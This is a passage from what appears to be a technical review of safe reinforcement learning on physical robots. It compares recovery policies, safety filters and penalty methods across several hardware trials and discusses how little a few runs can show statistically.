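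On this task, simply adding a penalty to the learner's objective, without a recovery policy, led to 37 unsafe events. That was about as many as with a recovery policy whose ordinary critic was often wrong. The case for a hybrid design depends on whether the penalty and recovery policy work better together, which the study didn't test.

SEVI had the highest success rate even though it also stores the action the robot executed, a choice that almost stopped the task policy from succeeding in Recovery RL's ablation. This may be because SEVI's learner also keeps training on 50 successful demonstrations, which may fill some gaps in the executed data.

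Even with SEVI, the arm had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. That rate may be acceptable if the event is a connector pressed too hard, but it would be far too high for a hard limit, such as contact with a person.

### Filters on simple machines

Recovery policies dominate the hardware trials so far. The accurate models that safety filters need are easiest to get for simple machines.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) trained a learner on a single-joint laboratory device. Before training, their method uses a mathematical model of the device to work out which combinations of state and action are safe. A combination is unsafe if it breaks a limit or leads past a "point of no return", after which no action can prevent a violation. During training, a filter projects each unsafe action the learner proposes onto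 this safe set.

The slow calculations happen in advance, so the filter doesn't have to solve a planning problem at every control step. But the set can be very large. If the joint's state is an angle and a speed, a grid with 100 points for each of these and for the action has a million combinations. As with reachability analysis, the number grows too fast for a robot with many joints. Schäfer and colleagues report that, on the physical device, the learner explored successfully and converged. The design relies on the filter for safety and doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier.

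*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* includes an experiment on a physical cart that balances a pole, with limits on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Its baselines include a Lagrangian learner, a control barrier function (CBF) filter, and a filter that switches to a safe controller. These are separate methods, so this study doesn't combine a Lagrange multiplier with a filter either.

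Daneshmand and colleagues, whose simulations showed most clearly when recovery policies fail, have not yet tested their method on a physical robot. They also warn that it would not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

### Accidents that the counts leave out

Most of these systems need examples of failure before training starts, and the published failure counts don't include them. For the da Vinci task, Thananjeyan and colleagues first recorded 6,000 steps in which they steered the arm towards obstacles, and 649 of them contained a violation. Li and colleagues guided their arm into failures on purpose. Shithil and Liu set SEVI's thresholds with 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task, which is more than three times as many failures as in the average SEVI training run on the USB task. Yang and colleagues adjusted their trigger set by running a random policy on the A1.

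Staged failures probably do less damage than accidents during free exploration, because a person can use a slow arm or a cheap object. But if a robot only needs to learn one task, collecting these examples may require more failures than the recovery policy later prevents. Ha and colleagues didn't need examples of failure, because tilt limits are easy to write down.

### How much a few runs can show

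This table brings together the trials that reported results from learning on the robot:

| Trial | Multiplier in the task learner? | Second controller | Hardware baseline | Runs and training time | Failures | Human resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, Minitaur, flat ground | Yes | Stand-up controller, only after a fall | None | 3 runs of about 1.5 hours | Falls counted only in simulation | 0, 0 and 2 |
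| Ha and colleagues, Minitaur, mattress and doormats | Yes | Same | None | 5.5 and 4.5 hours | Same | 20–30 |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, da Vinci arm | No | Learned recovery policy | SAC and a Lagrangian learner | 3 runs per method; time not given | Success–violation ratio 3 times the next best | Not given |
| Yang and colleagues, A1 | No | Tuned recovery controller | Recovery RL, first update only | 102 minutes over three tasks; runs not given | 0, 0 and fewer than 5 falls | None in the two tasks without falls |
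| Li and colleagues, Franka arm | No | Recovery policy with a world model | Uni-O4, no multiplier | 50 episodes per task | 73.1% fewer failed state–action pairs | Not given |
| Shithil and Liu, Franka arm | No | Recovery policy with an uncertainty rule | Five methods, none a true pairing | 3 runs of 3 hours per method | 15 unsafe events per run; next best 32 | Not given |
| Schäfer and colleagues, one-joint device | No | Filter with a precomputed safe set | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

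The failure columns can't be used to rank the methods, because the robots had different tasks and a failure could mean a fall, a failed state–action pair or a connector pressed too hard.

The small amount of data also limits what each trial shows by itself. The A1 did not fall in 74 minutes of walking and catwalk training. If falls happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in time T is e^(−rT), which drops to 5% when rT is about 3. A rate of up to about 2.4 falls per hour is therefore plausible. The Minitaur result is even less certain, because only three runs were made. Two of them needed no manual reset, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share of reset-free runs anywhere between 9% and 99%.

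Three runs per method are enough to detect a large difference. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other only once in 20 comparisons. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events, with a standard deviation of 4, while the baseline with an ordinary critic averaged 35, with a standard deviation of 3. This difference is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be luck, at least for this arm and this connector.

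The effect of a multiplier beside a working recovery policy could be much smaller, and it becomes harder to measure as the recovery policy improves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates, r₁ and r₂, at the 5% level, each method needs a training time of roughly

T = 7.8 × (r₁ + r₂)/(r₁ − r₂)²

If a multiplier cut failures from two per hour to one, this formula would give about 24 hours per method, or eight runs as long as Shithil and Liu's.

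Counting proposed violations would take far less time. If the second controller blocks 98% of them, two failures per hour correspond to 100 proposed violations per hour, and one failure per hour corresponds to 50. The same formula then gives about half an hour. In practice it would take longer, because the formula assumes that proposals are independent, and repeated proposals of the same collision are not. Counting each cluster of repeated proposals once would reduce this problem and still provide more data than waiting for the robot to fall.
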